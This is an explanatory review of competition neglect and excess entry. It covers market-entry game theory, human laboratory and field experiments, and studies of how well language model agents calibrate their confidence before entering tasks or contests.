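# Do language model agents neglect competitors when deciding to enter markets or contests?

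## Entry decisions and what it means to neglect rivals

An entry decision is a choice about whether to join an activity that becomes less rewarding as more people join it. Examples include opening a café on a street that already has five, applying for a fellowship, and buying into a trading strategy that other funds can copy. The outcome depends on the entrant's own ability and on how many others enter, but people seem to think mostly about their own ability. In *What competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma studied company founders, professionals who had considered founding a company but had not, and participants in a market-entry experiment. All three groups explained their decisions mainly by their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. This habit, called competition neglect, is deciding based on one's own prospects while giving too little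 weight to how many rivals will enter or how they will act.

Software agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make some of these decisions too. Because few researchers have directly tested whether such agents neglect their competitors, much of the evidence comes from similar situations.

The hunt for security flaws in software is one of them. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, and usually only the first person to report a flaw is paid. Google's advice page for bug hunters, *Duplicates*, acknowledges that weeks of investigation can be wasted because somebody else reported the same bug a few days earlier, or in one case a few seconds earlier. AI tools have made duplicate reports routine in at least one large project, the Linux kernel, which is the core of the Linux operating system. *Linux kernel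 rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the project's revised instructions for reporting flaws. In the security team's experience, bugs that people find with AI help "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". The team therefore wants fixes for such bugs published immediately, since secrecy would protect nobody. A kernel maintainer who signs as greg k-h (2026) reported that different groups were sending in the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Another maintainer, Willy Tarreau, cited by Tom's Hardware, counted five to ten reports a day on the kernel's security list in March 2026, compared with two or three a week two years before.

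Each of those hunters may have reasoned soundly about the flaw itself. The tool had found a real flaw, and a real flaw is worth reporting. But the hunters could not tell from the flaw how many other people had run a similar tool on the same code.

This closely resembles market entry. A hunter chooses where to search, spends time or money on the search, and earns less if rivals search in the same place. The duplicates show that many searchers arrive at the same spot together, but we can't tell from them whether anyone made a mistake in going there. Nobody recorded what the hunters expected of their rivals, and a search that costs a few dollars can be worth running even if most of its finds turn out to be duplicates.

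### The market-entry game

Economists strip such situations down to the market-entry game, in which each player chooses to enter or stay out and entering pays less the more others enter. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, and Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska (2026), in *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games*, use the same simple version. There are N players, who decide independently and at the same moment. A player who stays out receives a fixed payoff v. If m players enter, each of them receives

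v + h(c − m)

where c is the capacity of the market and h is the amount that every additional entrant takes from each of the others. Entering beats staying out while m is below c, pays exactly the same when m equals c, and is worse after that. A "loss" in this game therefore means earning less than v, which might still be a positive sum of money. All entrants earn the same, so skill plays no part yet.

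A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. In this game, an equilibrium in which nobody randomises must meet two conditions. An entrant who left would get v, so no entrant gains by leaving as long as m is at most c. An outsider who entered would raise the count to m + 1 and receive v + h(c − m − 1), so no outsider gains by entering as long as m is at least c − 1. If c is a whole number, both conditions hold if and only if c or c − 1 players enter.

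With twelve players and a capacity of six, five or six players enter in equilibrium, but the theory does not determine which ones. There are 924 ways to pick six entrants and 792 ways to pick five, and twelve strangers who cannot talk have no obvious way to agree on one of these 1,716 arrangements. Duffy and Hopkins suggest that when players have identical incentives and play only once, the natural candidate is the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone enters with the same probability.

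To find the probability, call it p and suppose everybody uses it. A player will leave the choice to chance only if entering and staying out pay the same on average. Someone who enters expects (N − 1)p rivals, so the average number of entrants, counting that player, is 1 + (N − 1)p. Entering pays v on average when this number equals c, which gives

p = (c − 1)/(N − 1)

With N = 12 and c = 6, p is 5/11, or about 0.45, and the expected number of entrants is 12 × 5/11, or about 5.5. Even when everyone plays the equilibrium strategy, more than six players enter in roughly 27% of rounds. One overcrowded market is therefore poor evidence that anyone neglected their rivals.

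A player who ignores rivals altogether counts only themselves as an entrant, expects v + 5h, and enters every time, because v + 5h is more than v for any positive h. If all twelve players think this way, m is 12 and each receives v − 6h. With v at 10 and h at 1, each expects 15 but receives 4, and could have received 10 by staying out.

Partial neglect of rivals is enough to produce such a bad result. A player who cares only about the average payoff should enter whenever the expected number of rivals is below c − 1, which is five here. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player faces exactly five rivals on average. A player who expects four rivals therefore enters, just as one who expects none would, and if all twelve players expect one rival too few, all twelve enter.

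### Three benchmarks for excess entry

Excess entry means more entrants than some benchmark, so whether a researcher finds it often depends on the benchmark chosen. These benchmarks can differ widely, as the payoffs for the twelve-player game show.

| Number of entrants | Each entrant's payoff compared with v | Combined payoff of entrants compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3h | +9h |
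| 5 | +h | +5h |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | −h | −7h |
| 12 | −6h | −72h |

The equilibrium benchmark is the number of entrants that correct reasoning by self-interested players would produce: five or six if nobody randomises, and 5.5 on average if everybody uses p. The break-even benchmark is the capacity itself, six, beyond which entrants would have done better to stay out. The social optimum is the number that makes the players best off as a group. Their combined gain is h × m(c − m), which is largest at m = c/2, so only three should enter. (A fuller account would add customers, who may well benefit from a fourth or fifth competitor.)

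The social optimum is so far below the other benchmarks because an entrant has no selfish reason to count the h that it takes from everybody else in the market, even if it misjudges nothing. *Learning in Crowded Markets* (Kondor and Zawadowski, 2019) reaches a similar result in a richer model, where investors can pay to learn how good they are compared with others before they enter. In that model, the decisions that are best for each investor are generally not best for society. A market that averages four entrants is overcrowded by the social benchmark and undercrowded by the other two. An average of 5.8 is above the symmetric equilibrium but below break-even. The equilibrium benchmark is usually the right one for a claim about competition neglect, because it already allows for ordinary self-interest.

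### Four errors behind the same crowd

Suppose nine of the twelve players enter, round after round. That is too many by any of the benchmarks, but we can't identify the cause from the count alone. At least four different errors could produce it, and they call for different remedies. To show all of them, we add differences in skill to the game, with the six best entrants earning more than v and the rest earning less.

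A player may overrate its ability relative to others, which psychologists call overplacement. A player at the 40th percentile who believes it is at the 70th will enter contests that only better players should enter. It may still know exactly how many rivals will enter, so announcing that number would not correct the error, though honest feedback about past results might.

Other players know their own ability but lack an accurate count of entrants, and they forecast too few. The bug hunter who assumes that nobody else is scanning an obscure driver is one example. In a variant of this error, a player would forecast well if asked but decides without making a forecast. The two errors look the same from outside, and an experimenter can tell them apart only by asking for the forecast separately from the decision.

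Reference-group neglect is the subtler error of comparing oneself with people in general and forgetting that those who enter chose to because they too expect to do well. Camerer and Lovallo (1999) named it in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, after an experiment with contests of skill. Suppose a programmer correctly believes they are better than 70% of all programmers and correctly expects eleven rivals in a contest, but only the top half of programmers enter. The programmer is better than just 40% of that group, those between the 50th and 70th percentiles of all programmers. Eleven rivals drawn from all programmers would include about 3.3 who are better, so the programmer could expect to finish around fourth. Eleven drawn from the top half would include about 6.6 who are better, which means finishing seventh or eighth and missing the six places that pay.

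The size of the correction depends on how closely entry follows skill. If people enter on a whim, or if unskilled people are as confident as skilled ones, the entrants are about as skilled as the general population and the 70th percentile is still about right.

Players who avoid the other errors can still make the remaining one. If all twelve players in the simple game without skill expect five rivals, the correct average for the symmetric equilibrium, then entering and staying out look equally good, and each player needs a way to break the tie. If they all break it the same way, they all enter or all stay out, and the forecast of five is wrong because it assumed that players choose independently. Anticipating this does not help. A player who expects all the others to enter should stay out, but if everyone reasons that way, nobody enters and the available profits go unclaimed. Games in which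 players gain by choosing differently from one another are called anti-coordination games. Shared insight cannot solve them unless something makes the players differ, such as a private coin toss for each player or an agreed order.

Each player has to toss a separate coin, though. If a single toss with the equilibrium entry probability of 0.45 decides for all twelve players, their action correlation (how far their choices move together, from 0 to 1) is 1. Average entry is still 5.5, as in equilibrium, so a researcher who looked only at that average would not detect the correlation. But each round has either twelve entrants or none, so every entrant gets v − 6h, and the average player earns about 2.7h less per round than by never entering.

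### Language model agents and their copies

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. It becomes an agent when other software connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. The software gives the model a goal, the model writes the next step, such as a web search or a payment, and the software carries out that step and returns the result. This repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out.

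Language model agents already choose which businesses to start. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI models come up with their own business ideas and compete for real profit. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three leading models each started five businesses without human help, with $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and email for each business. Their ventures included Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow. All fifteen lost money, and the model that lost least, GPT-6.2 Astra, made no sales. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300 and instructions to make as much money as possible, but they brought in no revenue. These were real entry decisions, but the losses don't measure competition neglect, because a business can fail within three days for lack of customers as easily as from having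 too many rivals.

These agents differ from human entrepreneurs in that many of them can run on the same model. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set in training, and all customers who use the same version of a model get the same weights. Their agents may still act differently, because customers supply different instructions and data and the software usually picks each word with some randomness, but the agents share a way of judging things. If the model is optimistic, a dozen agents running on it are likely to be optimistic too, while in a group of a dozen human founders, some people's excess optimism would be partly offset by other people's gloom.

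Copies also lack the small differences that let people settle into different roles over time. Duffy and Hopkins analysed how players learn over repeated rounds of the market-entry game. When one player happens to enter often, entry becomes less attractive to the others, who then enter a little less. In the long run, some players always enter and the others always stay out. In the two-player case without random noise, this process fails only if both players start out exactly alike. Noise normally breaks such a tie, because players who randomise independently build up different histories. But copies that meet only once, or that start each session with no memory of the previous one, have no such histories to learn from. Even with memory, settling into roles takes time. Bou Dagher and colleagues show mathematically, for one such learning rule, that average entry settles near capacity sooner than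 individual players settle into fixed roles.

A copy's own conclusions are also evidence about its rivals. If an agent works out from public information that a niche is empty, other copies with the same information have probably done the same, and once they all enter, the niche is no longer empty.

How strongly this applies depends on how similar the copies are, and the limited evidence from bug hunting is mixed. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, argues that a hundred runs of one model give "variations of one kind", and reports that easy findings pay less as automation crowds that end of the market. Sprague runs HackerOne, a bounty platform whose business depends on human hunters, and gives no measurements of how similar the runs are. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports a test by the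 security company Echo that seems to point the other way. Three models from three developers searched the same code with the same framework. Of the 121 distinct potential issues they found, only one was common to all three, while 100 came from a single model. This is encouraging for markets in which competitors use different models, but it is weak evidence about markets in which they all use the same one, which would require comparing runs of a single model.

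## Human experiments on excess entry

When skill plays no part, people are surprisingly good at the market-entry game. Reinhard Selten and Werner Güth introduced it in 1982, and in 1988 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a trial in which the number of entrants was close to capacity even though players could not communicate. "To a psychologist, it looks like magic," he wrote. In the 1990s, Amnon Rapoport, Ido Erev and colleagues ran larger versions, some with groups of twenty and a capacity that changed from round to round. Entry followed capacity closely, with slightly too many entrants when capacity was small and slightly too few when it was large. But few individual players entered with close to the equilibrium probability, and some mostly entered while others mostly stayed out.

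These experiments tested entry decisions directly. People can evidently predict how many others will enter when all entrants earn the same. So if too many people enter real markets, the main reason is probably not that they are generally unable to predict how many rivals they will face.

### Ranking by chance and by skill

In their 1999 experiment, Camerer and Lovallo changed the game so that an entrant's rank mattered. Each player had a $10 stake and learned the number of paid places, c (2, 4, 6 or 8), before deciding whether to enter. Players who stayed out kept their stake. The top c entrants shared $50, and the other entrants lost $10. Higher ranks earned more. With four paid places, for example, the prizes were $20, $15, $10 and $5.

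Ranks were random in 12 of the 24 rounds. In the other 12, they depended on how well players solved puzzles or, in most sessions, answered a quiz on sports and current events. Players didn't learn their ranks until everyone had made all their entry decisions.

Suppose m players enter and m is at least c. The winners receive $50 between them, and each of the other m − c entrants loses $10. The entrants' total profit is therefore

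50 − 10(m − c)

which reaches zero when m is c + 5. Camerer and Lovallo called c the capacity, but it is really the number of paid places. Five more people can enter before the average entrant starts to lose money, so the break-even benchmark is c + 5. For players who care only about average earnings and know nothing about their rank, the equilibrium without randomising is c + 4 or c + 5.

Average total profit was $16.87 per round when chance decided the ranks and −$1.56 when skill did. By the formula, there were on average about 3.3 more entrants than paid places in the chance rounds and 5.2 more in the skill rounds. Entry was slightly below the equilibrium benchmark in the chance rounds and barely above the break-even benchmark in the skill rounds. The evidence of bias is the difference of almost two entrants, because the same people, with the same attitudes to risk, played both kinds of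 round.

Players also forecast the number of entrants in each round and earned money for correct forecasts. Most of these forecasts were unbiased, so the excess entry didn't come from players expecting too few competitors. Camerer and Lovallo used each forecast of F entrants to calculate how much the player expected the average entrant to earn, which is (50 − 10(F − c))/F. For example, someone who forecasts ten entrants for four places expects the average entrant to lose $1. Entering then makes sense only for a player who expects to beat most of the others. In the skill rounds, players entered contests they expected to be profitable for themselves and unprofitable for other entrants.

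For half of the sessions, Camerer and Lovallo told people in advance that their pay would depend on skill and that very good players might earn a lot of money. Anyone who volunteered after hearing this should have expected strong opponents. Among ordinary recruits, average profit fell by about $9 between chance rounds and skill rounds, from $19.79 to $10.83. Among the volunteers it fell by about $27, from $13.96 to −$13.13, so ranking by skill attracted roughly three times as many extra entrants as it did among ordinary recruits. Camerer and Lovallo attribute the difference to reference-group neglect, meaning that the volunteers did not sufficiently consider that everyone else in the room had also volunteered.

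Another possible reason is that the volunteers were already unusually prone to overplacement, in which case they would have entered too often against ordinary recruits too. Cain, Moore and Haran (2013) point out in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* that selecting people for confidence also selects them for overconfidence. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could have volunteers choose once against other volunteers and once against a random sample, and tell them which group they face. Volunteers who enter equally often against both are neglecting the reference group.

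### Easy and hard contests

People crowd into some contests of skill and avoid others, which they would not do if they simply thought too well of themselves. When Moore and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task in their entry experiment, too many people entered the industry that looked easy and too few entered the one that looked hard, according to Collins's summary in *Overconfidence*. Moore and Cain (2007), in *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, also found too much entry into easy contests, and the excess persisted through twelve rounds with full feedback.

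Cain and colleagues measured this preference against an equilibrium benchmark. Their 160 participants, in blocks of 40, took an easy quiz and a hard quiz and then chose which one to compete on. One contest had a $90 prize and the other a $45 prize. Entrants received lottery tickets according to their rank within their chosen contest, and one ticket won the prize. In equilibrium, about two-thirds of participants should choose the $90 contest, whichever quiz it uses, because a prize twice as large can support twice as many competitors.

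When the easy quiz had the larger prize, 70% of participants chose it, which is close to equilibrium. When it had the smaller prize, 64% still chose it, almost double the equilibrium share of one-third. In that condition, the easy contest was worth an average of $1.76 to its entrants, while the hard one was worth $6.21. Across both conditions, 74 of the 107 people who chose the easy quiz would have done better in the other contest, compared with 11 of the 53 who chose the hard quiz. Cain and colleagues had expected prize size to matter a lot, because people in earlier experiments with pure lotteries had divided themselves almost perfectly among prizes of different sizes.

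Participants expected most people to choose the easy quiz, though their average prediction of 59% was somewhat too low. They had also underestimated their own scores on it, guessing 5.9 out of 10 when the true average was 7.0. The two groups of entrants differed in how they thought they compared with others. People tended to compete where they believed they had an advantage, and more of them believed this about the easy quiz.

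A second experiment, with another 160 people, added the option of skipping both contests for a 10% chance of $15. Only 15% took it, and 64% still chose the easy quiz. Half of the participants had to estimate everyone's scores and choices before making their own choice, but this made practically no difference, with 65% of them choosing the easy quiz compared with 64% of those who chose first.

### Why an easy task makes people feel superior

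Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* describes the same reversal outside entry games. On easy tasks, people underestimate their own performance but believe they are better than others, while on hard tasks they overestimate their performance but believe they are worse. Moore and Cain's explanation, differential regression, does not assume that people are vain.

Suppose people expect an average score of 5 out of 10 on a quiz they haven't seen. The quiz turns out to be easy, and everybody scores 8. One player has a fair idea of how it went and guesses 7 for their own score. The player has much less evidence about the others, so they stay closer to the original expectation and guess 6 for them. The player has underestimated everybody but still believes they are a point ahead. If the quiz is hard and everybody scores 2, the same reasoning might lead the player to guess 3 for themselves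 and 4 for the others, and so to feel below average. Each guess is sensible given the evidence, but if a whole group reasons this way, too many people will enter the easy contest and too few will enter the hard one.

If this is the whole explanation, better information about rivals should correct these errors. Moore and Small (2007) provide some support, finding that such errors shrink when people get accurate information about how others performed. But people also seem to make poor use of what they already know about their rivals.

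The best evidence for this comes from *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions* (Windschitl, Kruger and Simms, 2003), which studied how people judge their chances in contests, one part of an entry decision. The experiments introduced advantages or handicaps that applied to every competitor. Such a change may help one competitor and hurt another, but it can't raise or lower everyone's chance of winning. Yet of 89 students asked how a graduate-level final exam would affect their chances of finishing in the top half of a class, 70 said it would hurt them and 2 said it would help. When the instructor added ten points to everyone's score, 45 of the 89 thought their chances would improve.

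In another experiment, students about to play a trivia game in pairs estimated their chances of winning each possible category. One of the two had to win, so the estimates should have averaged 50%. They averaged 63% for easy categories, such as fast food chains, and 19% for hard ones, such as Baroque music. All fifty students were more optimistic about the easy categories.

Windschitl and colleagues repeated the game with 160 students and asked them to rate their own and their opponents' knowledge of each category from 1 to 7. The students knew that easy categories were easy for both players, rating their own knowledge at 4.9 on average and their opponents' at 5.0. Yet those who estimated their own chances in these categories gave themselves a 55% chance of winning. Differential regression can't explain this, because it requires people to rate their opponents lower. It does fit the hard categories,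 where students rated themselves at 2.1 and their opponents at 2.5. Statistically, the students' estimates of their own chances depended on how much they thought they knew and hardly at all on how much they thought their opponents knew.

The wording of the question mattered too. Other students in the same experiment estimated their *opponent's* chance of winning, and their answers differed by only about 9 percentage points between easy and hard categories, compared with 30 points among those who estimated their own. The students rating opponents still thought them less likely to win easy categories than hard ones, as if they were mostly thinking about themselves even then. When students imagined playing a stranger, they rated their own chance of winning 32 points higher for easy categories than for hard ones, but only 11 points higher when they imagined playing a friend.

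One of the experiments resembles market entry more closely because participants staked something on the outcome. Ninety-seven students played poker for chips, and in half of the hands ten of the 52 cards were wild, meaning they could stand in for any other card. Students bet 23% to 29% more in those hands, even though their opponents were just as likely to get the wild cards. They bet more even before looking at their cards.

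Cain and colleagues interpreted their own experiments differently. Thinking about others first had not changed anyone's choice, so they argued that people mostly underestimate their competitors rather than neglect them. But their data are also consistent with neglect. They used each participant's own estimates of scores and entry to calculate which contest that participant should have considered more valuable. Only 46% chose that contest in the first experiment and 44% in the second, no better than chance. People who make a reasonable forecast of their rivals but ignore it when choosing are still neglecting the competition.

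People in the first experiment also wrote about their choices. Of those who mentioned the expected amount of competition, 72% had picked the contest that was worth more to them, compared with 44% of the rest. Perhaps people who think of competition unprompted also know how to take it into account, whereas people who are required to forecast it may treat the forecast as a separate exercise.

### A taste for betting on oneself

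Grieco and Hogarth (2004), in *Excess entry, ambiguity seeking, and competence*, proposed that people might enter contests of skill because they enjoy betting on their own abilities, rather than because they are overconfident. Their participants took a general knowledge test and then made six choices between pairs of gambles. One gamble in each pair offered a 50% chance of winning. The other offered a chance equal to the participant's percentile on the test, which the participant did not know. A control group made the same choices but was told only that the second probability was unknown.

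Participants whose odds depended on their test results chose the uncertain gamble 47% of the time, compared with 33% for the control group. Overconfidence didn't seem to explain the difference. People who took a hard version of the test overestimated their scores by 2.4 points out of 20, and those who took an easy version underestimated theirs by 1.8, but the two groups chose the uncertain gamble about equally often.

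This is weaker evidence against Camerer and Lovallo's explanation than it first appears. Grieco and Hogarth measured overconfidence as the gap between estimated and actual scores, a kind of confidence that did little to explain entry in Cain and colleagues' experiments. Belief about one's relative standing matters more. On average, these participants thought they had a 58% chance of winning the uncertain gamble, which made it a better bet than a coin toss if they were right. Their average belief was in fact correct, because low scorers had tended to leave before the gambling began. Grieco and Hogarth tried to correct for this by removing the eight highest scorers. That lowered the true average to 50% and left the difference from the control group intact, but it didn't change what the remaining participants had believed.

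A preference for using one's skills could still increase entry, since it would explain why people enter skill contests more readily than lotteries with the same odds. But it can't fully explain entry, because people leave money unclaimed in hard contests, which depend on skill too. The experiment also differs from market entry because nobody's choice of gamble reduced anyone else's payoff.

The changes after participants learned their scores are harder to dismiss. Those who had taken the hard test found that they had done worse than they thought, and their average number of uncertain gambles fell from 3.2 to 1.7 out of six. Those who had taken the easy test found that they had done better than they thought, and their average rose from 2.6 to 3.8. But the odds depended on rank, and participants could tell little about their rank from a raw score without knowing how the others did. Grieco and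 Hogarth call this mistake reference-group neglect. It is closer to the mistake of the students who expected ten extra points for everyone to improve their own position, since it doesn't involve forgetting that rivals chose to enter.

### Replications and markets outside the laboratory

Camerer and Lovallo's main result has not held up well. In *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Danková and Servátka (2019) repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women. Six of the original eight sessions had included only men. The table compares average total profit per round in the two studies.

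| Sessions | 1999, chance | 1999, skill | 2019, chance | 2019, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $16.87 | −$1.56 | $29.27 | $26.15 |
| Ordinary recruits | $19.79 | $10.83 | $25.21 | $23.75 |
| Volunteers who knew skill would count | $13.96 | −$13.13 | $33.33 | $28.54 |

Profits were again lower when skill decided the ranks, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.19). The average number of entrants rose only from 5.75 to 6.26. As in the original, profits fell somewhat more among volunteers, but that difference could also easily be chance. In a second experiment by Danková and Servátka, which ranked people by how well they added numbers, neither skill ranking nor self-selection had a detectable effect on entry. Only the finding that players forecast entry accurately clearly replicated. In the skill rounds of the first experiment, they forecast an average of 6.23 entrants, which was almost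 exactly right.

Danková and Servátka conclude that the original finding does not extend to groups of both sexes. Women in their volunteer sessions did enter less often, which was reasonable because they scored lower on the sports and current events quiz. But if women's caution had hidden an overconfidence effect, the effect should still have appeared among the men, and the difference between skill and chance rounds was not detectably larger for men than for women. The choice of quiz questions may matter more than the mix of sexes, since results on easy and hard contests suggest that a quiz students find difficult should attract few or no extra entrants. Both studies were also small, with eight groups of players each, and the main statistical test treated rounds played by the same group as independent evidence, which makes the original result look more certain than it was.

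For real markets, some of the most direct evidence comes from eBay, where sellers choose when their auctions end. More buyers are online in the evening, but other sellers know that too. In *eBay's Crowded Evenings* (2010), Simonsohn examined 14,973 auctions and found that a disproportionate share ended during peak bidding hours. Those auctions were less likely to sell and fetched lower prices. By the equilibrium benchmark, under which no time slot should pay better than another, too many sellers had chosen the evening. The pattern was stronger among sellers who had probably picked their ending time on purpose, so laziness is an unlikely cause. Sellers seem to have considered the number of buyers but neglected the competition. Nobody asked them to forecast the number of competing auctions, so we can't tell whether they expected too few or didn't consider them at all.

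Cain and colleagues looked for the easy-task effect across 118 American industries. They asked 277 people at one university how confident they were that they understood what it takes to run a business in each industry, and compared the answers with each industry's start-up rate. Industries that seemed easier had more new firms relative to their size, even after allowing for perceived barriers to entry. Eating and drinking places had 446 start-ups a year for every 10,000 existing firms, while banks and other depository institutions had 113. This fits the laboratory results but adds little to them, because people may think an industry is easy when they see many newcomers, and a high rate of entry can't be judged excessive without information about profits.

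Surveys of founders show the same gap between judgments of oneself and of others. In a 1988 survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 81% gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, but only 39% gave any business like theirs the same odds. These entrepreneurs had already entered, so their optimism may partly be a result of that decision rather than its cause.

### Predictions for any agent

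The human experiments suggest how to tell the possible causes of excess entry apart.

| Error | When skill decides ranks instead of chance | Easy contests compared with hard ones | What should reduce the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts too few entrants | Enters too often in both cases | Enters both too often | An accurate count of entrants |
| Knows less about rivals than about itself | Depends on difficulty | Too much entry into easy ones, too little into hard ones | Accurate information about rivals' performance |
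| Knows about rivals but gives them little weight | Depends on difficulty | Too much entry into easy ones, too little into hard ones | A decision procedure that makes it use its own forecasts |
| Likes to bet on its own skill | Enters more often even at equal odds | Enters more often where it feels competent | Unlikely to respond to better forecasts |

The second and third errors produce the same pattern of entry, but they lead to different behavior when every competitor gains the same advantage. If an agent receives a better tool and learns that all its rivals have the same one, it should be no more willing to enter unless it can use the tool better than they can. An agent that only lacks information about its rivals can correct itself once it learns this, but one that gives rivals little weight will still become more optimistic.

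An agent that shows reference-group neglect will enter just as often against confident volunteers as against rivals drawn at random, even when more confident rivals tend to be more skilled.

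## How language models judge their own chances

Before entering a contest, an agent needs to judge whether it can do the work and whether it can do it better than the other entrants. Researchers have measured the first judgment in language models much more often than the second. For entry decisions, the most relevant measurements are of a model's confidence before it attempts a task, since that is when an entrant has to decide.

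In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut showed models 1,140 short programming tasks and asked how likely they were to solve each one, warning that failure would have very bad consequences. The models attempted the tasks in a separate step. All of them expected to solve more tasks than they did, though most predicted better than chance which ones they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning because a model that reasons privately could have solved the task before stating its confidence.

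### Contracts that cost money

In their next experiment, each model played a software contractor and received nine contracts, one at a time, each for a single programming task. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it didn't. The model could see its earlier contracts and their results, so it could learn from them. The instructions were to maximise profit, and they described a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

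Barkan and colleagues ran 512 of these sequences. On average, the model could solve the tasks in half of a sequence's contracts, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every one. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

If a model accepts a share *a* of the contracts it can fulfil and a share *b* of those it can't, its average profit per contract in dollars is

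(a − b)/2

A model that accepts 96% of the solvable tasks and 85% of the unsolvable ones earns between 5 and 6 cents. If it required more confidence before accepting, those shares might drop to 65% and 35%, and it would earn 15 cents without getting any better at telling the tasks apart.

The models that learned from failure mostly improved in this way. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its offers and its profits had risen, although it was no better at distinguishing solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also became much more profitable. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. General ability did not reliably predict which models would learn, as Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even on the ninth contract, every model's estimates of its chance of success averaged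 above 50%, although the models had failed about half the time.

The models seem to have lost most of the profit by misjudging their chances rather than by choosing badly given their estimates. Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model accepted a contract whenever its stated chance of success exceeded some threshold, which could vary with its profits so far. Such thresholds predicted nearly all decisions. The study doesn't measure how many dollars were lost to each cause.

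This evidence is good but weaker than it looks. A very low threshold will fit any model that accepts almost everything, and the models gave their forecast and decision in the same line of text, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent. Barkan and colleagues also found that the decisions fit a utility function that rises with wealth, but this adds no support because their method produces a rising function from any thresholds between 0% and 100%.

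The models were more risk-averse than their instructions called for. Someone who only wants to maximise average profit should accept any contract with a better than even chance of success, but the models required a higher chance. This probably helped them, because it offset some of their overconfidence. A well-calibrated model with the same caution would have turned down profitable work.

A model's forecasts of its own success can be too high overall, or they can fail to distinguish the tasks it can solve from those it can't. Experience helped the better learners compensate for the first error but did little to reduce the second. Accepting a contract is like entering a market in that both involve a stake and a safe alternative, but no competitor could take the work or reduce what it paid.

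### Measurements from 2026

Newer models still overestimate their chances before they start. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks that required changes to large software projects. A copy of each model could read the code, but not run it, before forecasting whether the model would succeed. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked for forecasts based only on the task description, for jobs that an agent does by typing commands into a computer terminal. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated.

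| Model | Tasks | Actual success rate | Overestimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software projects | 35% | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software projects | 27% | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software projects | 22% | 77 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal, easier set | 73% | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal, harder set | 62% | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (a small model) | Terminal, easier set | 42% | 38 |
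| Qwen3.5-9B (a small model) | Terminal, harder set | 22% | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Conjectures it chose itself | 10% | 51 |

The conjectures are the closest of these to an entry decision, because the model chose which problems to attempt. It expected to settle about 54 of the 87 conjectures and settled 9. Choosing its own problems helps explain the size of the error, since anyone who picks the problems that look most promising will tend to pick those whose difficulty they have underestimated.

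Its forecasts were still useful for choosing among problems. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. Trying all 87 may also have been reasonable, since a 10% chance of settling an open conjecture may be worth a few hours of computing. The forecasts would do more harm where each failure is expensive.

The model also overlooked other people's earlier results. Published work had already settled six of the 100 conjectures, but the model listed five of those as open. Outside work settled three more after the model made its forecasts. This resembles, on a small scale, the bug hunters' problem with duplicates, although Khaitan and colleagues didn't ask the model how likely somebody else was to solve a problem first.

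Models from different companies often make the same mistakes about their chances of success, so their errors don't cancel out. Kaddour and colleagues had three models forecast whether they would succeed at each task before starting it. All three made the same forecast on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared forecasts were correct. Most entrants in a market could therefore be overconfident even if they use different models.

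Agents that have started a task are not much better at knowing when to give up. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through longer programming tasks. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident, and its average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its true success rate of 27%. But its confidence fell slightly more on the runs that succeeded than on those that failed, so quitting when confidence dropped would have ended some runs that went on to succeed.

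Agents can also be too pessimistic. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked them to forecast how long tasks would take, and most of the forecasts were too long. An agent that overestimates the time it needs may stay out of a market it should enter.

### Imagined rivals

An overconfident model will still judge its rank correctly if it overestimates every competitor as much as it overestimates itself. To measure overplacement, researchers therefore also need the model's estimates of its competitors.

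In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) adapted Moore and Healy's research on people to language models. They gave science questions, in groups of ten, to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3. Each model estimated how many it could answer correctly, and answered them in response to a separate prompt. It then repeated both steps while playing an expert, a layman and a randomly chosen person. The models predicted higher scores as experts and lower scores as laymen, but their actual scores hardly changed.

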